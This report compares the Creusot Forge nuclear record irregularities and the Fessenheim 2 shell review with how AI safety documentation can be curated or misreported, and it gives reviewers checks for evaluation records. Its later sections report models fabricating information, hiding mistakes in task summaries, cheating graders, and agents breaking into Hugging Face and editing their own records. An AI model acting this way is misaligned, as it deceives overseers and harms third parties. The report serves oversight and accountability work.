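*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Creusot Forge* (2019) records that the task force had found deviations from the ASME code as well as from internal rules, involving mechanical properties, dimensions, heat treatment, chemistry, gauging and ultrasonic examination. None of the deviations in the six notices from 2016 broke the code, so those notices had given too favourable a picture of the American parts.

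The inspectors concentrated on the external class. Their sample included at least one external deviation of each type, and every one that Framatome could not judge itself. The report lists 28 deviation notices in all. Framatome could not judge some deviations because it had not designed the equipment or did not have the design requirements, so it passed them to the customers. A forge is limited in what it can conclude about its own parts because it may know how strong the steel is without knowing what load the finished equipment has to carry.

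The NRC concluded that there was "reasonable assurance" that the forgings could perform their safety functions. Westinghouse, the American reactor company that had received deviation notices, had not yet finished its review, but its preliminary results showed no safety concerns. The NRC also accepted that the sampled forgings still met the applicable ASME requirements, although some had deviated from the code. The report doesn't explain how both can be true. Further analysis probably showed that those parts satisfied the code in another way, but confirming this would require the individual evaluations.

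The inspectors found two minor faults in Framatome's procedures. One procedure left out many of the American requirements for evaluating and reporting defects. The corrective action procedure was not properly linked to defect reporting, so staff could have fixed a problem without asking whether they also had to report it. Framatome opened a corrective action for each fault.

### What the forge hid about the Fessenheim 2 shell

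The French case required much more work. It concerned the lower shell of steam generator 335, a cylindrical section of its outer wall. The forge cast and forged the shell in December 2008 and should have cut off the feeder head, the reserve of metal at the top of the ingot where impurities collect.

Streibig (2018) examined this case for ASN in *Analyse des conséquences de l'anomalie de chutage de la virole basse*. The manufacturing programme required a cut of 510 millimetres after the third forging step. The piece then measured only 5,320 millimetres instead of 5,820, so the forge skipped the cut and noted this on an internal sheet. Later trimming removed about 150 millimetres, which left part of the feeder head in the shell.

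According to IRSN (2018), Areva knew the shell was not compliant but declared that it was. ASN issued a pressure-test certificate on 1 February 2012 without knowing about the missing cut, and EDF installed the generator that year. ASN later said it would not have issued the certificate if it had known, because Areva had no particular evidence to justify the departure.

Areva's *Le Creusot quality audit* (2016) reports that in May 2016, analysis of the internal record showed a departure from RCC-M, the French design and construction code. EDF shut the reactor down on 13 June, and ASN suspended the certificate on 18 July.

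French rules allowed a manufacturer to show that equipment conformed by following the code. Areva could no longer rely on the code, so ASN had no valid demonstration that the generator was fit for service. ASN did not have to prove that the shell was dangerous, and Areva had to provide a new demonstration before the reactor could restart.

### Testing two copies

Cutting test pieces from the shell would have destroyed it, so Areva made two copies at Le Creusot. It followed the process the forge had used in 2008, omitting the same cut, instead of the original plan. The melts contained 0.175% and 0.178% carbon, compared with 0.178% in the original. The forged copies were 5,189 and 5,302 millimetres long.

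ASN found Areva's first submissions, from July 2016 to January 2017, insufficient because Areva had not run similar enough tests on the two copies and had not tested a weld. Areva revised its file in June and October 2017.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which end contains feeder metal? | Manufacturing records, and etched surfaces on the generator and the copies | The upper end, at the weld to the middle shell |
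| How much carbon is there? | Chemical maps of the copies | Up to 0.28% at the weld and below |
| How much impact energy does the steel absorb? | 183 tests of the affected zone at 0°C | Eight results below 60 joules, the lowest 32 |
| How well does it resist the growth of a crack? | 110 fracture-toughness tests, all on the second copy | All above the code's minimum curve |
| Did welding weaken the metal beside the weld? | 48 impact tests on a welded sample | All results at 0°C above 60 joules |
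| Does the real generator contain cracks? | Ultrasonic inspection by EDF | None found |

The carbon result exceeded the code's limit of 0.22%, which applies to the area where manufacturers take acceptance samples, but was below the legal limit of 0.35% for welding. Areva had said that a result above the legal limit would make the shell unacceptable.

The eight low results in the impact tests show why passing acceptance tests can't rule out a local fault. The original acceptance samples came from the other end of the shell, where there was no feeder metal. Even samples from the affected zone could have passed. Eight of the 183 pieces, about 4.4%, fell below 60 joules, so if results were independent, six pieces taken at random would all have passed about 76% of the time.

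Six of the eight low results came from the first copy. Areva examined the broken surfaces of those six pieces and found that five had partly split along the boundaries between grains. IRSN said this was unexpected at 0°C in unirradiated steel of this type. It also objected that all 110 fracture-toughness tests used material from the second copy, so they could not show how much toughness varied from one forging to another.

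IRSN recommended toughness tests on the first copy, and further work on the unusual breaks, within six months, but it did not make these tests a condition for restarting the reactor. Framatome, the new name for Areva's reactor business, presented its analysis of the breaks to ASN's experts before they gave their opinion.

### The reference temperature

IRSN and Streibig both insisted on also measuring the steel's reference temperature, which marks where this kind of steel changes from tough when warm to brittle when cold. To find it, a laboratory drops a weight on prepared samples at different temperatures and combines the results with those of impact tests. A higher reference temperature is worse because the steel becomes brittle sooner as it cools.

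Areva had measured this temperature at the sound end of the second copy but not in the feeder metal. It argued that the 110 toughness results made the extra tests unnecessary. Streibig disagreed, because the code's minimum curve assumes that a part meets all the code's rules, and this shell did not. Areva agreed to run the tests, and the last results reached ASN days before the experts met.

| | Sound end | Affected end | Difference |
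|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | −12°C | −12°C | 0°C |
| Second copy | −27°C | −17°C | 10°C |

Areva's calculations had already allowed for a difference of 50°C, based on a shift of about 45°C in the impact results, so Areva did not need to repeat the calculations after the new measurements.

### From test results to a decision

For the calculations, Areva assumed that the inner wall contained a crack 5 millimetres deep and 30 millimetres long, the largest that inspections might have missed. It then calculated what would happen if cold water suddenly reached the hot wall. The result is a margin factor:

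margin factor = toughness of the steel / stress intensity at the crack

The stress intensity measures how strongly the load acts to open the crack. The calculation also includes regulatory safety coefficients of 2 for normal operation, 1.6 for incidents and 1.2 for highly improbable accidents. The margin factor must be at least 1 with these coefficients included.

For normal operation, the lowest factor was 1.58 with the emergency water supply at 7°C, the minimum the operating rules allowed, and 1.99 at 15°C. Although 1.58 was enough to pass, EDF undertook to keep the water at 15°C or above. The lowest factor overall, 1.33, was for a pressure test at 18°C, but EDF carries out such tests above 30°C.

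IRSN found events that Areva had left out of its list of cold shocks, and gaps in the validation of the software that calculated water temperatures. Areva responded with deliberately unrealistic calculations in which the water cooled instantly from 100°C. When the temperature dropped to 12°C, the factor for normal operation was exactly 1. These calculations covered most of the uncertainty about the software, because no real event would cool the wall so abruptly.

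ASN's expert group met on 27 February 2018. GPESPN's *Avis relatif au dossier de justification de la tenue en service* (2018) concluded that the missing cut did not call the generator's fitness for service into question. On 12 March ASN lifted the suspension. ASN's *Décision no CODEP-CLG-2018-012743 du Président de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2018) gives these grounds:

- The copies represented the real shell well enough.
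- The inspections had found no harmful defects.
- The measured properties agreed with the assumptions in the original design calculations.
- The feeder metal had not affected ageing or weldability.

Framatome had also submitted a corrected description of the generator as the forge had actually made it. Any decision to keep such a part in service should include a corrected description. Otherwise the next engineer to assess the part would start from the false record.

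NucNet's *France's Regulator Says Fessenheim-2 Steam Generator Is Fit For Service* (2018) gave 31 March as the reactor's expected restart date, by which time it would have been offline for more than 21 months.

### Did the irregularities have "no safety consequences"?

EDF told ASN in June 2016 that the irregularities then known on its working reactors had no consequences for safety, except for the Fessenheim 2 shell, which it was still assessing. Later that year it extended this conclusion to every irregularity found by then.

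ASN and IRSN did their own analysis, starting with the 23 cases that seemed most significant for safety. ASN cleared 21 of these at the first review. It was still assessing a steam generator at Bugey 4, and Fessenheim 2 was under suspension. Greenpeace (2016) objected that the status of 60 other parts awaiting checks was unknown.

The technical evidence for EDF's claim is fairly strong. Codes and design calculations include margins, so a part can miss a requirement and still be strong enough. The Fessenheim shell was among the worst known cases, and it passed even with an assumed crack and severe cold shocks. ASN and IRSN's approval is more convincing because they had shown that they would reject an inadequate file. Framatome's completed review of the French records also found no part unfit for service.

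However, much of this evidence came from the forge itself, because reviewers recovered the original values from papers its staff had written. An unfavourable value in a private file is believable, since nobody had much reason to invent it. A favourable one deserves more doubt, particularly because Areva had found problems with how its Le Creusot laboratory carried out tensile tests. Framatome also cast and forged both test shells there. According to ASN, an independent organisation monitored the mechanical tests, so the results did not depend only on Framatome's word. But nobody tested metal from the real shell. *Commentaires sur l'avis IRSN 2022-00241*, from Global Chance, a French association that often criticises the nuclear industry, includes a proposal to take samples from it. Since Fessenheim 2 closed permanently in 2020, taking samples would no longer mean losing a working generator.

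The claim also covered only the cases known at the time. In June 2016 reviewers had not yet read most of the files, and the full review later found many more deviations. Framatome's finished review resolves much of this objection for France, but it could not find unrecorded deviations. Further problems can also change an earlier verdict. IRSN (2020) had to reassess the feeder metal in the Fessenheim shell, this time together with a heat-treatment deviation at one of the same generator's welds.

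"No safety consequences" is therefore a reasonable description of the known French cases, if it means that reviewers found no part unfit for service. That finding doesn't show that the forge made safe decisions. When its staff let manufacturing continue in 2008, they had none of the toughness results or crack calculations that later justified keeping the shell. Areva needed two full-size copies of the shell and more than a year to produce that evidence.

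IRSN made a similar point in its opinion on the Fessenheim shell. It said that under break preclusion, safety depends above all on the manufacturer strictly following qualified processes, which this manufacturer had knowingly failed to do. IRSN therefore said the technical justification was only one element in judging the generator.

Two members of the expert group, Jean-Claude Autret and Yves Marignac, listened to the discussion but declined to help draft the opinion, because they considered that the anomaly arose in a context of fraud. The other experts could answer ASN's question of whether the generator was fit for service, but their answer could easily be taken as approval of how Areva had behaved.

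ASN judged the forge's conduct separately from the safety of the parts. When it published the list of irregularities in 2016, it said they revealed "unacceptable practices" regardless of their actual consequences for safety, and that the file review had to continue. When it allowed the Fessenheim generator back into service, it said the decision did not prejudge any legal proceedings over the forge's irregularities.

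## How AI safety documentation can be falsified or curated

Reviewers could find out how the forge had made the Fessenheim 2 shell because its staff had kept their internal papers. AI developers also have internal records behind the documents they publish, but outsiders rarely see those records. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its evaluations (tests of what the model can do or tends to do) and its safeguards. Some also write a safety case, an argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

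### The records behind a system card

In a typical evaluation, a program called a harness gives the model a task and lets it use tools such as a web browser. The harness saves a transcript, the full log of the model's outputs and actions in that run. A grader, which may be a person, a short program or another AI model, then marks the run as a pass or a fail. Staff decide which runs to exclude, calculate the results and draft the text, and managers approve it.

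| AI record | What it contains | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Run log | Every run started, with its date, settings and outcome | Furnace charts and the test machine's log |
| Transcript | Everything the model did in one run | The original reading from one test |
| Grader output | The mark for that run, and perhaps the reason | The result on the laboratory's certificate |
| List of excluded runs | The runs that staff left out, and why | Tests that the laboratory declared invalid |
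| Version record | The version of the model used in each run | The number that links a test piece to a part |
| Drafts and comments | Earlier wording and objections from staff | Internal deviation sheets |
| Sign-off | Who approved the document, and on what evidence | The signature on an acceptance form |
| System card or safety case | Selected results and the developer's conclusions | The delivered report |

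The system card and the safety case correspond to the delivered report, and everything else in the table corresponds to the manufacturing file, if the developer keeps it.

The version record matters because developers save many versions of a model during training, and may test one and release another. Test results for one version may not hold for the next.

Repeating a test is also much easier for an AI developer than for a forge. Creusot Forge could break each test piece only once, but a developer can run the same evaluation a hundred times and get different scores, because a model's answers vary partly at random. The developer's position is therefore closer to that of Chubu Electric at Hamaoka, where staff could choose among many valid results.

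### Errors, omissions and inventions

Of the six faults a record can have, curated selection is the best documented in AI. Evidence for the other five is limited, and some of it concerns mistakes made by models rather than by the companies that develop them.

The Japanese version of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, contains what looks like a small honest error, probably in translation. In the English version, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, an outside tester, calls Astra "the best model we've ever tested". In the Japanese version, he calls it the best model that OpenAI has ever tested. The error turns an outside tester's comparison into the company's own.

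The closest AI case to an **omission** may not strictly be one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed that its agents, models that act through software tools, wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which OpenAI did not control. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events. If he is right, those laws did not require OpenAI to report them, and the lack of disclosure alone doesn't prove that it intended to mislead.

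Nobody has publicly shown that a developer reported an altered value in a system card. This is only weak reassurance, because before 2016 nobody had publicly shown that Creusot Forge altered values in its records either, and outsiders can rarely compare a system card with the transcripts behind it.

There is also no publicly known case of a developer's staff using an invented value or a forged certificate in a safety document. Models have done something similar in their own work. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models, which according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures, as models evade oversight* included fabricating information and uploading files to the internet without permission in order to cite them. The uploads are the closest parallel to a forged certificate, because a reader who follows such a citation finds a real document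 and may not realise that the model put it there. Hindustan Times does not connect either behaviour with the contents of a system card.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site statistically converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few developers test several variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models.

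Singh and colleagues tested how much scores vary by chance by submitting the same model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error of each score is about 10.7 points, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between identical models.

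The gain grows with the number of attempts. The best of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors above the mean, so a developer that entered 27 identical models and published the best score would overstate the model's score by about 21 points. Real variants differ, and choosing a better one is legitimate if the developer then releases it, but part of the best score will still be due to luck. Singh and colleagues also tried two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them.

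This resembles Chubu's Method 1, except that the site allowed the private tests and, as far as the study shows, Meta had not given anyone a false account of them. Singh and colleagues could not see the final scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure what Meta gained. They disclose that some of them work for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard. But their repeat test measures how much the scores vary by chance, so it doesn't depend on anyone's view of Meta.

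They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. The Korean cable buyers faced a similar risk, since a genuine test result can come from a different product than the one supplied.

An Arena score measures voters' preferences, not safety. But the same selection would work on a safety evaluation, and a reader could not detect it from the published score.

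### Two harnesses, two scores

A developer can also get a different result from one model by changing the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra:

- 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep
- 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

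Both scores are real. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued for the second kind of set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's own harness, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. The argument is reasonable if customers will use the model with those settings.

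A score can mislead readers when it is reported without the harness used to obtain it. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch post gave Astra's 99.9% without naming the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. The mixed comparison makes Astra's score almost 13 times Sol's, but on the Standard harness it was about eight times as high. TNW adds that Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting turned off.

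A model's test score is hard to interpret without knowing the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools, just as an impact test result is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. In safety testing, the misleading score may also be the lower one. A developer that wanted to show that a model could not carry out a cyberattack could test it only with a weak harness and still report every number in the system card accurately.

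### Three ways to count cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

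| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

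By publishing all three figures, METR showed how much the result depended on the rule. A developer that published only the 11.3 hours, or only the 270, would have made the same data look far more certain. Areva was similarly open about its two invalid tensile tests on the Flamanville sister dome.

A weaker point in METR's report is that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. METR says there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

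### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A system card can also be disputed without anyone questioning its test results. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's published safety framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

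OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card, where it limited the requirement to some cases of high cyber risk. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation.

The disagreement is about what the framework required, so more test data would not settle it. OpenAI's clarification may reflect what it had always meant, but a developer that explains a requirement in the same document that reports whether it complied could adjust the requirement to fit the result. A reader should compare the system card with the version of the framework that was in effect before the release.

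### When the model writes the record

An AI model can write the test code, carry out the task and summarise what happened, and the same model or a related one can grade the transcript. Nuclear records have no equivalent, because a steel test piece plays no part in documenting its own test. There is good evidence that models sometimes misreport their own work.

In a 2025 study by OpenAI, the most common failures were simple deceptions, such as a model claiming to have finished a task when it had not (reported in Dataconomy, 2025). The six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 included instructions to conceal mistakes in task summaries, which a busy reviewer is likely to read instead of the transcripts. METR reports that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

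OpenAI chose the six cases, so they can't show how often this happens. *Rest assured* (Mother Jones, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most of the results are not public. OpenAI has said it will disclose behaviour that challenges a claim in a published safety assessment, which would at least let readers know when a system card needs correcting.

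The risk also differs greatly between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured how often models exploited gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan designed the tests, so the rates may differ in ordinary evaluation work.

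Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, and the model misbehaves in 50 of them. A second model grades the transcripts and flags only 20 of the 50 cases, so the system card reports a rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%. No person has changed or left out anything, and the card matches the grader's marks. To find the other 30 cases, a checker would have to go back to the transcripts.

A record is falsified only if its author knew it was wrong, which is hard to establish when the author is a model. "Misreporting" is therefore a safer word for what the model does. A person who copies a model's inaccurate summary into a system card in good faith has made an honest error, though perhaps a careless one.

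According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting test settings. A result in OpenAI's launch post for Astra shows why this is needed. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Whether Astra also ran without safeguards is unclear from the post's wording. The significance of the 0% also depends on the number of runs, since no failures in 20 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and no failures in 1,000 runs with a rate of up to 0.3%.

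Even a complete and accurate transcript may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Anthropic warns in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests and behave differently during them, or deliberately underperform (Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Developers can sometimes look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had found Astra's chain of thought could reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

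### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers can meet this requirement by publishing a finished report, such as a system card.

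| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the developer's own framework | The same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to the European Commission on request |
| Protection for honest mistakes | Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | The same | Fines require intent or negligence |
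| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The California wording is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has almost identical text. In both states the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every developer above the computing threshold, but the penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the New York legislature originally set that state's penalties at $10 million and $30 million.

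A curated record could count as "misleading" even if every entry in it is true. But the statement has to concern catastrophic risk or the developer's own framework, so neither law is likely to cover a selected Chatbot Arena score. The protection for honest mistakes also requires the developer to have acted both in good faith and reasonably. A developer that published a model's summary without checking it might meet the first condition but not the second.

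New York's original 2025 text also banned knowing omissions, according to National Law Review. The final text does not mention omissions separately. It does require developers to report incidents in which a model deceives them to subvert monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most false task summaries would probably not meet these conditions.

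Enforcement in California is at an early stage. At the end of September 2026, the state's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not establish that OpenAI made a false statement.

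Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, explicitly covers incomplete information, so it addresses omissions more directly than the American laws do. However, this part of the article applies to what a developer tells the Commission, not what it publishes in a system card. Unlike California law, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has no general ban on false statements. Developers that sign the code agree to control the quality and integrity of their documentation and to protect it from unintended alteration. Those whose models pose the greatest risks also agree to give the EU's AI Office random samples of inputs and outputs from their evaluations.

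US rules on keeping records are weaker than Europe's. Signatories to the European code must keep descriptions of their evaluations and results for ten years after release. The two American laws require a developer to keep only the text it redacts from published documents, for five years. New York's 2025 text had required developers to keep their safety protocols for as long as they deployed the model plus five years, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The accuracy and retention provisions in the two states' laws do not require developers to keep run logs, transcripts or excluded runs, so a developer could publish an accurate summary and then immediately delete the transcripts without breaching those provisions.

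## Checking the evidence behind an AI safety claim

A reviewer can check a system card only if the developer still has the records behind it. The reviewer should therefore first ask the developer to keep every run log, transcript and draft for all the evaluations in the card. Chubu Electric rewrote data for 69 cases after the Japanese regulator started asking questions, so the reviewer should also copy the full run list before naming the result they want to check.

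In this invented example, a developer tests whether its model can break into a practice computer network. The developer's safety framework allows release without extra safeguards only if the model succeeds in fewer than 10% of runs. The system card reports 2 successes in 40 runs, or 5%.

Even if that record is complete, it is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would succeed at most twice in 40 runs about 22% of the time.

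### Seven checks

The costs below are rough guesses for an evaluation of this size.

| Check | Nuclear case behind it | Cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace one published number to its raw runs | Gravelines 5, where EDF compared the forge's test report with the file sent to ASN | A day | True results that someone selected |
| 2. Compare the run list with compute or billing logs | French plants, where access logs contradicted signatures | A day or two | Runs under another project's name, or on machines outside the log |
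| 3. Read a random sample of excluded runs | Hamaoka, where Chubu left out the sets it had not chosen | A few days | Deleted or altered transcripts |
| 4. Compare drafts | Tsuruga 2, where borehole descriptions changed between versions | Half a day | Decisions that staff made in meetings |
| 5. Rerun part of the test on the same model version | Fessenheim 2, where Areva made and tested two copies of the shell | Computing time, and a few days of staff time | A retired model, or one that recognises the test |
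| 6. Ask outside testers directly | South Korea, where the Canadian laboratory had the true cable results | A few emails | A contract that lets the developer block the answer |
| 7. Interview staff and offer a protected channel | TEPCO, where a GE inspector reported the hidden cracks | About an hour per person, plus permanent staff for the channel | Fear of dismissal |

A reviewer with little time should do at least the first three, which are quick and are enough to find the problem in this example.

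### From 40 runs to 70

The reviewer should choose which number to trace, usually one that the release decision depended on. Here, they trace the 5% back to the calculation, then to a list of 40 run numbers, and finally to the 40 transcripts. They check that the grader marked the runs correctly and that every run used the model version that the developer released.

In the example, the model succeeded in two of the 40 runs, as the card reports, so a reviewer who stopped here would approve the card.

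The next check needs a record of the runs that doesn't come from the people who wrote the card. This could be a cloud provider's bill or the log of the software that assigns jobs to the developer's machines. In the example, the compute log contains 70 runs. Even if it recorded only machine time, the reviewer could notice the difference, because at about two hours a run, 40 runs would take 80 hours and 70 would take 140.

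The other 30 runs may have an innocent explanation, since staff often do trial runs before the real test and machines crash. The reviewer should ask why staff excluded each run and when they wrote the reason down. A reason recorded before anyone saw the outcome deserves more trust than one recorded afterwards. The reviewer can also check whether the 40 published runs include any with the fault given as the reason for an exclusion. If staff excluded successful runs, citing a slow network connection, but kept failed runs with the same problem, the network was probably not the real reason.

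### Reading the excluded runs

The model succeeded in nine of the 30 excluded runs, but the reviewer doesn't know this yet. They draw eight of the 30 transcripts at random. There are 5,852,925 ways to choose eight transcripts from 30, and 203,490 of them contain only failures. The chance of drawing at least one success is therefore:

1 − 203,490 / 5,852,925 = 96.5%

As with the forge's archive, this assumes that the reviewer recognises every success they read. A reviewer who skims and recognises only half of them has about a 75% chance of noticing one.

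After finding one success, the reviewer should read all 30. The full count is 11 successes in 70 runs, or 15.7%, which is above the limit.

The exclusions were also probably related to the results. If staff had picked 30 of the 70 runs without regard to outcome, they would have picked nine or more of the 11 successes only about 0.6% of the time. But a valid reason for excluding a run can also be connected with success. Suppose a faulty set-up had shown the model the answer in four of the nine excluded successes, and in no other runs. Removing those four would leave 7 successes in 66 runs, or 10.6%. If there were a fifth such run, removing it too would leave 6 in 65, or 9.2%, and the model would pass. The reviewer therefore has to judge the reason for each exclusion separately.

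Even the full count doesn't prove that the model exceeds the limit, since a model with a true success rate of 10% would succeed 11 or more times in 70 runs about 9% of the time. But the developer had to show that the rate was below 10%, and it has not. ASN put the same burden of proof on Areva over the Fessenheim 2 shell.

### Drafts and new runs

Earlier drafts can help show what the developer knew. Suppose a draft from two weeks before release gives the rate as 15.7%, and a manager asks staff in a comment to "look again at the outliers". A card that reports 2 successes in 40 selected runs is a curated record under the definitions used for nuclear records. If its author had seen the draft and the card also states that the developer ran the test only 40 times, it is a falsified record.

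A reviewer can rerun the test without knowing about the exclusions. If the true success rate is 15.7%, 40 new runs have only about a 4% chance of producing two or fewer successes, but about a 23% chance of producing four or fewer, which is a rate of 10% or less. Around 200 runs would reduce the margin of error to roughly five percentage points either way, just enough to distinguish 15.7% from 10%.

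The new runs have to use the same model version, harness, tools and time limits as the originals. The developer supplies the model and could substitute a version with stronger safeguards, just as a Korean cable supplier could have sent a laboratory someone else's cable. The reviewer should therefore check that the model file's digital fingerprint matches the one in the version record.

### Asking testers and staff

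If the card cites an outside tester, the reviewer should ask that tester for its own copy of the report, all the results, the model version and the test harness. The reviewer should also ask what access the tester requested and did not get. Some testers' contracts will keep them from answering freely, and the reviewer should then report the finding as unconfirmed, as an inspector would with a certificate that nobody could verify.

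Interviews work best with broad questions, such as "Which results did you expect to see in the card?", because they don't reveal what the reviewer already knows or who told them. The Japanese ministry should have asked TEPCO for all its inspection reports for the same reason. Managers and company lawyers should not be in the room. Staff also need a way to talk to someone outside the company, who should replace their names with pseudonyms, as ASNR does.

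Fear can keep employees from talking to reviewers. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk.

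### What METR could see after the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed public example of outsiders checking a developer's records is an investigation of an incident rather than a system card. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another started exchanging messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about the program that scored their tasks, so that they could cheat without failing.

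METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what OpenAI showed the investigators. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

| Available to the investigators | Not available, or outside the agreed scope |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning | The internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
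| More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board | Direct access to OpenAI's computer systems |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Events before 26 June or after 13 July |
| Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis | How the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well safeguards worked |

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to read a larger one. If they had written their final report after the first visit, a reader could not have known how much was missing.

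They then made the same kind of comparison as the second check in the table, drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the actions they could read covered a little over 90% of that activity.

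The agents wrote the message board themselves and sometimes tried to edit or delete entries, so it was not a perfect independent record. According to OpenAI, by 19 July, a day before it copied the data, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the copy in any important way but could not rule this out.

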